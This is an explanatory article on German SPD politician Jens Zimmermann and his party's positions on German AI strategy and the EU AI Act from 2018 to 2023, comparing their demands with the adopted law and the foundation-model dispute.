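# Jens Zimmermann on the EU AI Act and German AI Policy

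## Zimmermann's office and the German AI strategy, 2013 to 2021

Jens Zimmermann, born in 1981, is a German politician of the Social Democratic Party (SPD) who sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, from October 2013 until 25 March 2025. He was his parliamentary group's spokesperson on digital policy for close to six of those years, and possibly longer. During that time the European Union drafted, negotiated and adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, its law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

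Zimmermann wrote none of the EU AI Act and had no vote on it. His statements are of interest because his party governed Germany while the Act took shape, first as junior partner to Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and from December 2021 at the head of the "traffic light" coalition with the Greens and the liberal FDP. The federal government negotiated for Germany in Brussels, so the demands of the party's digital politicians can be compared with what their own government did.

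### Career

Zimmermann comes from Groß-Umstadt in Hesse and trained in business administration. According to *Jens Zimmermann*, his speaker profile for the 2019 re:publica internet conference, he wrote his doctoral thesis on status and customer loyalty and then worked as a freelance lecturer and consultant. He entered the Bundestag in 2013 through the SPD's state list for Hesse and joined the finance and digital committees. His finance work included money laundering throughout his time in parliament.

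By 2019 Zimmermann led the SPD members on the digital committee. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 73. Sitzung* (2021), the minutes of a committee meeting in February 2021, lists five full members from the SPD. He sat in the digital working group of the coalition talks after the 2017 election, and in the 2021 talks he led the SPD's side of that group, opposite Malte Spitz for the Greens and Andreas Pinkwart for the FDP. He also won the constituency of Odenwald in 2021. He lost it to Patricia Lips of the CDU in February 2025, and with it his place in parliament.

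Press releases from the SPD parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion) document Zimmermann's time as spokesperson. *SPD begrüßt die Einsetzung des Digitalrates* (2018), a statement of 22 August 2018 on a new expert council for the government, gives his title as "netzpolitischer Sprecher" (spokesperson on internet policy). By November 2018 it was "digitalpolitischer Sprecher" (spokesperson on digital policy), and he still used that title on 11 June 2024.

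### What a spokesperson can do about an EU law

A parliamentary group's spokesperson presents its position on one policy field and leads its members on the matching committee. The detailed work on a single bill usually falls to a rapporteur (*Berichterstatter*), a member the group assigns to that bill. The SPD's rapporteur for the AI Act was Parsa Marvi, who co-signed the group's statement on the draft, *KI-Verordnung* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2022). A press release in Zimmermann's name may therefore rest largely on a colleague's work, and it is better evidence of the group's position than of his private opinion.

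EU regulations apply directly in every member state without passing through national parliaments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes them, and it published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, each settle their own position. Negotiators from both then work out a compromise with the Commission in talks known as the trilogue, and the text becomes law once Parliament and Council have approved it. In the Council, such a law needs the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany has nearly a fifth of that population, which gives its government more weight than any other, but not enough to block a law alone.

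The Bundestag can influence how the German government negotiates EU laws. Under Article 23 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, the government must let the Bundestag state its position before taking part in EU lawmaking. The government must take that position into account in the negotiations, but can depart from it. Members of the governing parties also have informal access to ministers, and the Bundestag passes the national law that designates the authorities responsible for enforcing the AI Act.

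The Act takes a risk-based approach, in which the rules for an AI system grow stricter with the risk of its use. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour in ways that bring them unjustified disadvantages elsewhere. High-risk systems, for example in hiring, credit checks or policing, are allowed, but their makers must manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and show that it meets the requirements before they sell it. Chatbots and AI-generated images must be disclosed as such. Most other software faces no new obligations. Because the category depends on the use, the same image-recognition program can be unregulated in a photo album and high-risk at a border. Large models that serve many purposes fit this scheme badly, and the legislators later gave them a separate chapter.

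### The AI strategy of 2018

In key points dated 18 July 2018, the German federal government promised an AI strategy by the end of November, in time for its Digital Summit in Nuremberg (Bundesregierung, 2018). The cabinet adopted the strategy on 15 November.

Research minister Anja Karliczek explained the plan to parliament three months later, as recorded in the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 81. Sitzung* (2019). The government would invest three billion euros by 2025, help smaller companies use AI, and create 100 new professorships. It would link the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence with newer centres in Berlin, Munich, Dortmund and Tübingen. Karliczek also wanted European values to be guard rails for the technology, but the measures she listed were about research, talent and business.

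Joana Cotar of the far-right AfD replied that the sum came to 500 million euros a year, which was tiny compared with the 150 billion dollars that China would invest by 2030. The annual figure is right, but the Chinese one looks like a misreading. Beijing's 2017 plan set a target of about 150 billion dollars for the size of the country's core AI industry, not for state investment. Cotar made a stronger point about the professorships when she asked why sought-after specialists would come to Germany for ordinary university salaries.

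Few of Zimmermann's own statements on AI from before 2022 are on the public record, and most of them concern data. He made his main comment on the strategy on 14 November 2018 with Sören Bartol, a deputy leader of the group, in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Wichtige digitalpolitische Weichenstellungen* (2018). They welcomed the three billion euros as a way to make Germany and Europe a leading location, but objected that the government called data sharing a condition of innovation without making a concrete proposal for a legal framework. The SPD had sketched one, the "Data for All Act", to open up the stores of data that benefit only a few internet giants while keeping data protection intact. They also insisted that the strategy be updated continuously and said that the digital committee would push for this.

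The legal gap they named concerned who may access and use which data. The statement does not mention bans or duties for risky AI systems. SPD colleagues went further in that direction a day later. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz weitergedacht* (2018), Manja Schüle, Bernd Westphal and Kerstin Tack said that AI had to follow ethical guidelines if society was to accept it, and that employees' well-being had to count alongside productivity.

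The digital committee was poorly placed to influence the AI strategy, because the Bundestag gave the lead to its research committee and the digital committee was one of eleven others consulted. Schüle, Falko Mohrs and René Röspel spoke for the SPD in the debate of February 2019. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* records that Röspel also spoke for the group in 2020, when a parliamentary commission of inquiry on AI delivered its final report after two years of work by 38 members and experts. At this stage, research and labour politicians dealt with AI at least as much as Zimmermann did.

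In August 2018, five months into the joint government, Zimmermann published a statement on the expert council that was fairly blunt for a coalition politician. He complained of the "egoisms" of the ministries and said that all of them must wake from their digital "Sleeping Beauty slumber". He also warned that the council must not obscure the fact that the chancellor, the head of the chancellery Helge Braun and the minister of state for digitalisation Dorothee Bär were responsible for coordination.

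### The update of 2020 and a later verdict

The early results were programmes and pilot projects. In a written answer published by the Bundestag, the government reported approved measures to bring AI to smaller firms, a handbook for testing new technology under relaxed rules, and an innovation competition that had drawn 130 applications. In its stimulus package of June 2020, the coalition decided to raise planned AI funding from three to five billion euros by 2025. The government published an updated strategy that December (Bundesregierung, 2020). Both funding totals were promised over several years, and neither shows how much money had reached universities and companies by a given date.

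When the OECD reviewed AI in Germany, Zimmermann said in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *OECD-Bericht zu KI* (2024) that the German AI strategy had strengthened German and European competitiveness and that Germany was therefore among the world's leading countries in AI research. He added that the coalition had updated the strategy where it mattered, including with an AI action plan.

The causal claim is doubtful because much of the strength that the OECD praised was older than the strategy. Karliczek had told parliament in 2019 that Germany already had an internationally competitive research landscape and had funded AI research "for many, many years". Three federal ministries had also commissioned the review, but the OECD still found that the state and its administration needed to do more. Zimmermann had complained about access to data in 2018. Nearly six years later, the remedy was still in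 preparation, and he pointed to a new data institute that would play a central role "in future".

### Early positions on European rules

The Bundestag took up AI regulation before there was a draft law. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a discussion document on possible AI rules. The coalition groups responded in September with a motion, the Bundestag's *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020). The motion is a good example of how the Bundestag can use Article 23, since it called on the government to secure a list of demands in the further negotiations.

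CDU/CSU and SPD supported the idea of Europe-wide rules but rejected a single solution for all systems. They argued that risk depends on how likely and how severe a harm would be, and that the same application can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The Commission had proposed only two risk classes, high and low. The groups wanted it to examine whether two were enough, given that the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body, had recommended five levels in 2019. They agreed that people must oversee high-risk systems. For low-risk uses, they were open to regulated self-regulation, in which industry writes its own rules within limits set by the state. They were sceptical of a central European supervisory agency and preferred closer cooperation between existing authorities.

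This was a compromise between two parties, and no part of it can be attributed to Zimmermann personally. He and Joe Weingarten spoke for the SPD when the Bundestag debated it on 11 September 2020. Digital policy was only half of Zimmermann's job, and the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 174. Sitzung* (2020) also lists him that day in the debate on an inquiry into the collapsed payments company Wirecard.

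In January 2021 the government produced a data strategy, a subject within Zimmermann's own field. He and his deputy Elvan Korkmaz-Emre welcomed it in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Deutschland hat endlich eine Datenstrategie* (2021), though they complained that the chancellery had informed parliament late. They credited the SPD with the commitment to data sharing and the principles for data trustees, intermediaries that manage access to people's data on their behalf. They said private trustees must not profit from the commercial use of that data. They also noted that the strategy upheld European data protection despite initial resistance from the CDU/CSU.

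Zimmermann spoke on the subject in the Bundestag on 11 February 2021 (*Stenografischer Bericht, 209. Sitzung*, 2021). He said that algorithms and data from our past decide whether we get a mobile phone contract at all. Turning to education, he asked whether people should be mere factors of production, adapted to digital change, or citizens able to shape their society. He adapted Kant's definition of enlightenment, speaking of liberation from a partly self-inflicted digital immaturity. He wanted schools, universities and vocational training to produce people who can critically question how decisions are made.

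The argument has merit, but it puts the burden on the person whom the algorithm rejects. Someone who understands credit scoring can still be refused a contract, and can inspect the score only if the law provides a way to do so. The speech contains no proposal for duties on those who build or use such systems. Two months later the Commission proposed such duties and included credit scoring among its high-risk uses.

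### The coalition agreement of 2021

Zimmermann had opened the same speech by saying that the CDU/CSU was sometimes a difficult partner in digital policy, and closed it by hoping for support from the liberals and Greens after the September election. The SPD went on to govern with the Greens and the liberal FDP, and the coalition agreement they presented in November 2021 backed the AI Act by name and endorsed a risk-based approach with several levels. The parties promised to protect digital civil rights, above all freedom from discrimination, and to define rules on liability. They wanted EU law to ban automated scoring of citizens by the state and biometric recognition in public spaces, such as identifying passers-by from their faces. They also planned a legal right to open government data and a new institute to make data more available.

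The three parties also promised to avoid regulating products before they reach the market where this would hamper innovation. This fit poorly with their other promises and with the Commission's draft, which centered on pre-market checks for high-risk systems. The wording could be read strictly or leniently, so each party could later cite the part it preferred.

Zimmermann led the SPD negotiators in the digital working group, so he helped shape the agreement. It is impossible to say how much he influenced it, because the groups met in private and the party leaders had the final say on the text. But from December 2021 he could cite a written government commitment that was unusually specific on biometric recognition.

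## What he asked of the AI Act in 2022 and what the law delivered

Zimmermann's fullest known statement on the AI Act is the 1 April 2022 press release he signed with Parsa Marvi. It came four months after the traffic light coalition took office, when Germany's position was still fairly open. The Merkel government had given no opinion on the Commission's draft and had left the matter to its successor, as the federal government explained in a written answer to the CDU/CSU.

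In the one-page text published by the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, Zimmermann and Marvi called on the government to push in Brussels for rules that enable innovation and protect fundamental rights. They wanted stricter rules for riskier uses, bans on social scoring and on biometric identification in public spaces, a public register of AI systems, a right to explanation and correction, and an early German supervisory authority. The adopted Act addresses all of these points, but some of the provisions were already in the draft, and the Act falls well short of the ban they wanted on biometric identification.

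### Stricter rules for riskier uses

Zimmermann and Marvi welcomed the risk-based approach and insisted that it apply when the state uses AI. The Act meets this demand, but the Commission's draft already did. It classed as high-risk the software that authorities use to decide on social benefits, assess suspects or examine asylum applications.

The main dispute was over how many systems would be classed as high-risk. In September 2022 the German government objected to a looser classification proposed by the Czech government, which then chaired the Council's negotiations. Marvi backed the objection in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022), which he signed with fellow rapporteur Armand Zorn. He said the Czech text would create a back door for providers of risky applications and called for independent checks of all high-risk systems. In January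 2023 Marvi and Zorn presented twelve points on the Act. According to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, Marvi wanted to keep the broad definition of AI, while Zorn wanted to extend the high-risk class. Zimmermann did not sign either statement.

They lost most of these arguments. The adopted Act defines AI more narrowly than the draft. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk even if it falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The provider must still register the system, so outsiders can at least see that it has claimed the exemption. Independent checks are also rarer than Marvi wanted. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its trial database, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that need a certificate from an outside testing body. Providers generally assess the others themselves.

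The high-risk rules will also start late. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the start for Annex III uses in December 2027, a delay of 16 months.

### Social scoring

The Act bans social scoring by private companies as well as by the state, while the coalition agreement had called only for a ban on scoring by the state. The Commission's draft also covered only the state, as slides from the Council of the EU on the draft's prohibitions show, and the civil liberties network Liberties criticised it for leaving out private companies. A Council compromise text extended the ban to them in November 2021, more than four months before the press release, so Zimmermann and Marvi cannot take credit for the change.

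Article 5(1)(c) of the adopted Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, bans AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A landlord who rejected tenants because of a score built from their social media posts would probably break this rule, but a bank that judged a loan application by the applicant's payment history would not.

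The text of the law therefore met this demand. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* page, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but its effect is hard to judge. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series reported that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice.

### Biometric identification in public spaces

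The draft banned only "real-time" identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, and it allowed exceptions. Liberties objected that the exceptions left no real prohibition, that police could collect recordings first and search them later, and that private companies and other authorities were exempt.

The adopted Article 5(1)(h) has the same basic design. Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

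- to search for missing persons or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- to locate or identify a suspect in one of the serious offences listed in Annex II, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

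Articles 5(2) to 5(7) then set the conditions:

- A national law must permit the use. Without one, police may not use live identification at all.
- Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. They must weigh the harm they want to prevent against the effects on everyone's rights, and respect limits on time, place and persons.
- They must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system. In urgent cases they can register it afterwards.
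- A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases police may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the application fails, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.
- No one may take a decision that harms a person's legal position solely on the basis of the system's output.
- Police must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use, and both report to the Commission every year.

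These conditions rule out permanent face recognition for general policing. But even when police search only for a targeted person, the cameras have to scan everyone who walks past. The ban also does not cover searches of recorded footage, which fall under the high-risk rules, or identification by private companies, which remains subject to data protection law.

Zimmermann and Marvi had made no such distinctions when they called biometric identification in public spaces a red line. The Act only partly meets their demand, and Marvi and Zorn regretted this in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* (2023).

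Germany could have gone further on its own, because Article 5(5) lets member states pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification. In an open letter of March 2024, the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch (2024) urged members of the Bundestag to ban all such identification, live or retrospective, and reminded the governing parties of their coalition agreement. The SPD's record looks weakest here, since its coalition had the majority to act without the EU. The coalition broke up that November without passing such a ban.

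German policy has since moved the other way. In April 2026, a year after Zimmermann left parliament, AlgorithmWatch (2026) commented on a security package that would let authorities match biometric data with publicly available material from the internet. The Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police could do this to avert dangers, investigators could do it to identify or find suspects and witnesses, and the migration office could do it to establish the identity of foreigners without valid papers. These searches are all retrospective, so the ban on live identification does not apply to them.

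Article 5(1)(e) may still be an obstacle, because it prohibits AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. A 2026 paper from the Bundestag argues that using face search tools such as PimEyes already breaks this rule, and calls for closing the gaps in the Act through the Omnibus negotiations or national guidance.

In January 2023 Marvi added emotion recognition to the group's red lines. The Act met this demand, too, only in part, banning emotion recognition in workplaces and education except for medical or safety reasons.

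### A public register

Zimmermann and Marvi wanted a public AI register to show people where AI systems are in use, particularly in public administration. The draft already provided for a publicly accessible EU database of stand-alone high-risk systems, as the US privacy organisation EPIC noted in *European Commission Proposes Risk-Based AI Regulation, Banning 'Unacceptable' Uses* (2021). But only providers had to register, so a citizen could have learned from it that a product existed but not which office used it.

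The adopted Act fixes this for much of the administration. In the European Commission's text, Article 49 requires public authorities to register their use of most Annex III systems before it begins, and Article 71 requires the entries to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Statewatch's *Annex II* lists a summary of the authority's fundamental rights impact assessment among the required information. A welfare office that uses high-risk software to decide on benefits would therefore have to disclose this publicly.

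Police, migration, asylum and border authorities register in a section that the public cannot see. They do not have to submit the summary, since Article 49(4) requires only contact details and a link to the provider's entry. Private companies need not register their use at all, so a job applicant cannot look up whether a company screens applications with AI. The demand was largely met for ordinary public offices, but not for the authorities whose decisions can deprive people of their liberty or their right to stay.

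### Explanation, correction and supervision

The right to explanation is the clearest addition to the Commission's draft. The draft contained duties for companies and authorities but no individual rights for the people affected, as the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc points out in *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024).

Article 86 of the AI Act now gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from whoever used an AI system to reach a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most Annex III systems if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

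In September 2022, Marvi wanted AI providers to make their algorithms' decisions understandable to citizens. Article 86 instead places the duty on the system's user, such as a bank that bought its scoring software and may know little about how it works. AlgoSoc doubted that this right to an explanation would have much practical effect, and *The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, found structural weaknesses in how it can be enforced.

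The Act delivered half of this demand, because Article 86 contains no right to correction. Data protection law lets people correct inaccurate personal data and contest some fully automated decisions. That helps someone whose file contains a debt they never had. It helps less when a model gives someone a bad rating based on accurate data, which is closer to the problem Zimmermann described in his 2021 speech about mobile phone contracts.

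Zimmermann and Marvi also wanted Germany to set up a national authority early, as some other countries had done. The draft already required every member state to designate authorities, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission* report on the proposal. Zimmermann and Marvi added the call for speed, but Germany missed the Act's August 2025 deadline for designating authorities.

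### The GDPR as a gold standard

Zimmermann and Marvi argued that Europe could lead in AI if it regulated as sensibly as it had with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which they said had become the "gold standard" for many countries. They expected the AI Act to set a worldwide standard too. The Commission had expressed a similar hope in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Zorn went further, calling the Act itself an international gold standard in the title of his contribution to Meinungsbarometer.info's *Wie gut kann die EU KI regulieren?* (2023).

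Brazil and other countries modelled data protection laws on the GDPR, and companies that sell worldwide often find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to maintain several versions of a product. The EU market is large enough that the same could plausibly happen with AI.

So far, few countries have followed. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observed in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. South Korea has come fairly close to the European model with its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, which sets duties for "high-impact" AI. But it has no comparable list of banned practices, and its fines are capped at 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars. Japan's AI law of May 2025 has no penalties at all. It is too early to say whether more countries will follow, since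 they cannot yet see how the high-risk rules work in practice, but the EU's decision to postpone those rules makes the Act harder to present as a model.

Critics also warned that strict rules would hurt small firms most, an argument the Bundestag's digital committee heard at its hearing on 26 September 2022 (*Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung*, 2022). Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI speaking for the industry association KI Bundesverband, said that small companies could not work through hundreds of pages of rules or afford legal disputes. He also claimed that every Google search would count as high-risk, which was wrong because the draft limited stand-alone high-risk systems to specific areas of use. His complaint that the definition of AI covered ordinary statistics was better founded. Michael Backes, who heads the CISPA research centre for information security, also found the definition too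 broad, although he thought the Act could give companies useful legal certainty.

Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, argued more persuasively that a company like Amazon Web Services could hire teams to handle the paperwork, and that complex rules therefore protect established firms from younger competitors. Andrulis had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but fixed compliance costs are a heavier burden for a small company.

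The April 2022 release offered small firms nothing specific. In January 2023 Zorn pointed to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under supervision. Andrulis had already told the committee that these would be of limited help, because customers bound by the Act would pass its requirements on to their suppliers. The EU has since accepted part of the small-firm objection. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act (2026) shows that the Act's support measures now also focus on "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business.

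## ChatGPT and the dispute over foundation models, 2023

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year and a half after the Commission had presented its draft of the AI Act. The draft ranked the risk of AI systems by their intended use. ChatGPT runs on a foundation model, a large model that can serve many purposes, so the model's risk could not be ranked by a single use.

The same model can write a birthday card, sort job applications or answer a patient's question about a drug. Under the draft, a company that built a hiring tool on it would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including checking training data that it usually cannot see. OpenAI knows the data but sells a model without a specific high-risk purpose, so it would have had few duties. Lawmakers could write separate rules for such models or class them all as high-risk, even when they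 were used only to write birthday cards.

In June 2023 the rapporteurs of Zimmermann's SPD parliamentary group welcomed binding rules for foundation models, but in November the SPD-led German government proposed codes of conduct instead. Zimmermann is not known to have commented publicly on the proposal.

### The hearing of May 2023

On 24 May 2023, the Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), Parsa Marvi asked all of the SPD's questions. He wanted to know what companies should disclose about their training data, how they could label AI-generated content, and what they owed the low-paid workers who filter traumatising material for them. Zimmermann was a member of the committee but did not speak.

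Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, told the committee that foundation models differ from earlier AI because they have no fixed purpose and their users are more numerous and less predictable. ChatGPT's website had received 1.8 billion visits in April. Since nobody could list all the risks in advance, she wanted continuous monitoring after release, with independent audits, so that companies would not be the only ones to decide which risks were foreseeable.

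The experts disagreed about who should carry the duties. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha, which develops foundation models, said that his company could neither foresee nor control what customers did with them. He compared the draft rules to making computer manufacturers answer for nasty letters written on their computers. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute replied that some risks, such as bias, data protection problems and misinformation, are in the technology wherever people use it. She compared a foundation model to clay. The supplier must make sure that the clay is not poisonous, the potter decides whether to make a vase or an ashtray, and the buyer can still hit someone over the head with the vase. She argued that all three should be liable for their part.

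Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), took a position in between. He wanted a few minimum standards for all models, for example on training data, and stricter rules only where someone uses a model for a high-risk purpose. He saw little sense in requiring a developer to work through a million possible uses in advance. He also thought developers and users would need rights to information from each other, because none of them knows enough to comply alone.

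A developer can test a model for general weaknesses even though, as Andrulis rightly said, it cannot predict every use. Catelijne Muller of the Dutch organisation ALLAI pointed out that OpenAI had itself described many of the risks of GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. A developer whose model tends to invent facts can say that it is a poor choice for medical diagnosis without knowing which hospital will buy it.

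### Parliament's position and the October debate

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. A new Article 28b would have required the developers of all foundation models to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy;
- check their training data for suitability and bias;
- test the model's performance and safety, with independent experts involved;
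- document the model for companies that build on it, and register it in an EU database.

Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Marvi praised the vote the same day in a press release by the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion. He called it a great success that the EU was the first to go beyond codes and voluntary commitments and create binding rules for such applications. Zorn warned against watering down Parliament's text in the trilogue.

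The Bundestag debated the Act on 13 October. Marvi, Zorn and Holger Becker spoke for the SPD (*Stenografischer Bericht 129. Sitzung*, 2023). Marvi supported the disclosure of copyrighted training material and wanted companies to limit their electricity and water use. He was also wary of broad exemptions for research, because OpenAI had started as a non-profit research organisation and now dominated the market.

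The CDU/CSU, then in opposition, wanted documentation duties only for very large developers of foundation models, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). It took the idea from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which has stricter rules for the biggest services. Helberger had also suggested that law as a model in May, though she did not want to exempt smaller developers from all responsibility. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP replied to the CDU/CSU that the AI strategies it had helped to write did not even mention generative AI. The same criticism applied to the SPD, which had also been in government when the cabinet adopted them.

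### The AI action plan

The government also responded to ChatGPT with funding. On 7 November 2023 the FDP-led research ministry presented an AI action plan and put its spending on AI at more than 1.6 billion euros over the legislative term, including programmes already under way.

Participants at the May hearing discussed 300 million euros for computing infrastructure on which German companies could train large models. Rasmus Rothe, who chaired the industry association KI Bundesverband, called this a good start, while the computer scientist Doris Weßels called it a drop in the ocean.

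In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Die deutsche Antwort auf ChatGPT* (2023), Holger Mann, the SPD's rapporteur, praised the plan's concrete measures and realistic view of AI. He stressed that businesses had to benefit from research and that teachers and pupils needed to understand the basics. Zimmermann's only known comment on the plan came in June 2024, when he cited it as an update of the AI strategy.

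### The joint paper of Germany, France and Italy

The economics ministers of Germany, France and Italy met in Rome in the autumn of 2023 and agreed to seek a common position on the AI Act. On 10 November, the news site Euractiv reported that France's opposition to binding rules for foundation models was already putting the whole law at risk. The three governments' joint paper became public later that month.

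Germany, France and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Slides by the law professor Schwartmann (2023) divide the idea into a code of conduct for developers, checks on their compliance, and a legal requirement to provide model cards, which are short documents on what a model can do, how its developer tested it and what its limits are. There would be no sanctions at first, according to the Euractiv report reposted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*.

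The three governments also opposed a compromise from Spain, which chaired the Council's negotiations and wanted stricter duties for the most powerful models (Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*). Together they represented about 47 percent of the EU's population, enough to deny the Council the required majority if just one more state joined them, since a blocking minority must include at least four states. Parliament rejected their proposal, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) predicted that an agreement would now be very difficult.

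The joint paper conflicted with what Marvi had said in June. He had praised rules that went beyond codes, but the government now wanted codes instead of such rules. Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a senior official at the justice ministry, later told the digital committee that the whole government had agreed on the paper. The SPD's ministers therefore shared responsibility for it.

Zimmermann may have disagreed with the paper, supported it or simply left the matter to his rapporteurs.

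### The arguments for and against self-regulation

Volker Wissing, the FDP minister for digital affairs and transport, wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He gave his reasons in a committee session on 13 December, documented in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023). He said that nobody could really judge how far a law on the technology would reach, and that AI was developing so quickly that the rules might soon no longer fit. Developers might then leave Europe. He preferred an international code of conduct, which he had proposed to the G7, because he said Europe could not control the security risks alone and companies everywhere would face similar rules.

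The industry association Bitkom added that developers could not assess risks effectively if they did not know how customers would use their models. Codes written with developers would also be easier to update than a law. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, for example, had no rules for generative AI, and lawmakers had to add them partway through the negotiations.

This is a good argument against detailed technical requirements in the law, but a weaker one against binding duties in general. A law can require developers to test their models and leave the methods to a code or a technical standard. Wissing's distinction also does little to help a small company that builds a medical product on someone else's model. If the developer withholds information about the model, regulating only the application puts the burden on the company that knows less.

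The main objection to self-regulation was that companies could ignore it. An expert at a Science Media Center (2023) press briefing on 7 December recalled that Elon Musk had withdrawn Twitter from a voluntary commitment when he no longer liked it. The comparison is imperfect, because the three governments wanted a mandatory scheme. But as long as there were no sanctions, a company that broke the code risked little beyond bad publicity.

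Table.Media reported on 30 November that Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation for foundation models. On the same day, the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2023) welcomed efforts to reconcile the two positions and noted that the Commission had proposed a compromise.

### The December deal and its two tiers

Negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December, after talks that lasted 38 hours, according to Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the digital committee. Spain negotiated for the Council, so no German minister took part in the talks. The final text calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and divides them into two tiers.

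Article 53 of the adopted Act applies to general-purpose models in both tiers. Their providers must:

- document how they trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can do and where its limits are;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

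Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Franziska Brantner, the Green state secretary at the economics ministry, told the committee that the government was critical of this exemption.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, which could, for example, help people develop biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also test them by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

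The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or multiplication). With 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second, a developer would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

A common rule of thumb estimates the total from the size of the model and of its training data:

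operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the values a model adjusts during training, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model of 2024, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.8 × 10^25, almost four times the threshold. When Funke-Kaiser asked in December 2023 which models were already above the threshold, Brantner named GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, based on what others had told the ministry.

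Bitkom objected that a model's size does not measure its risk. Marvi raised a similar concern in the committee, pointing to the trend towards smaller models and asking whether user numbers might be a better criterion. Their concern was reasonable, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing power. But the threshold has a practical advantage, because a developer can calculate the computing power before training begins, while the number of users is known only after release.

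The Commission can place a model below the computing-power threshold in the upper tier because of its capabilities or its reach, including the number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without reopening the whole law.

### Two readings of the result

On 10 December, Marvi and Zorn welcomed the deal in a release by the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion. They said it abandoned self-commitment for developers of foundation models and set stricter rules for models with systemic risk. They were also pleased that it did not class all generative AI as high-risk. They did not mention that their own government had proposed self-commitment.

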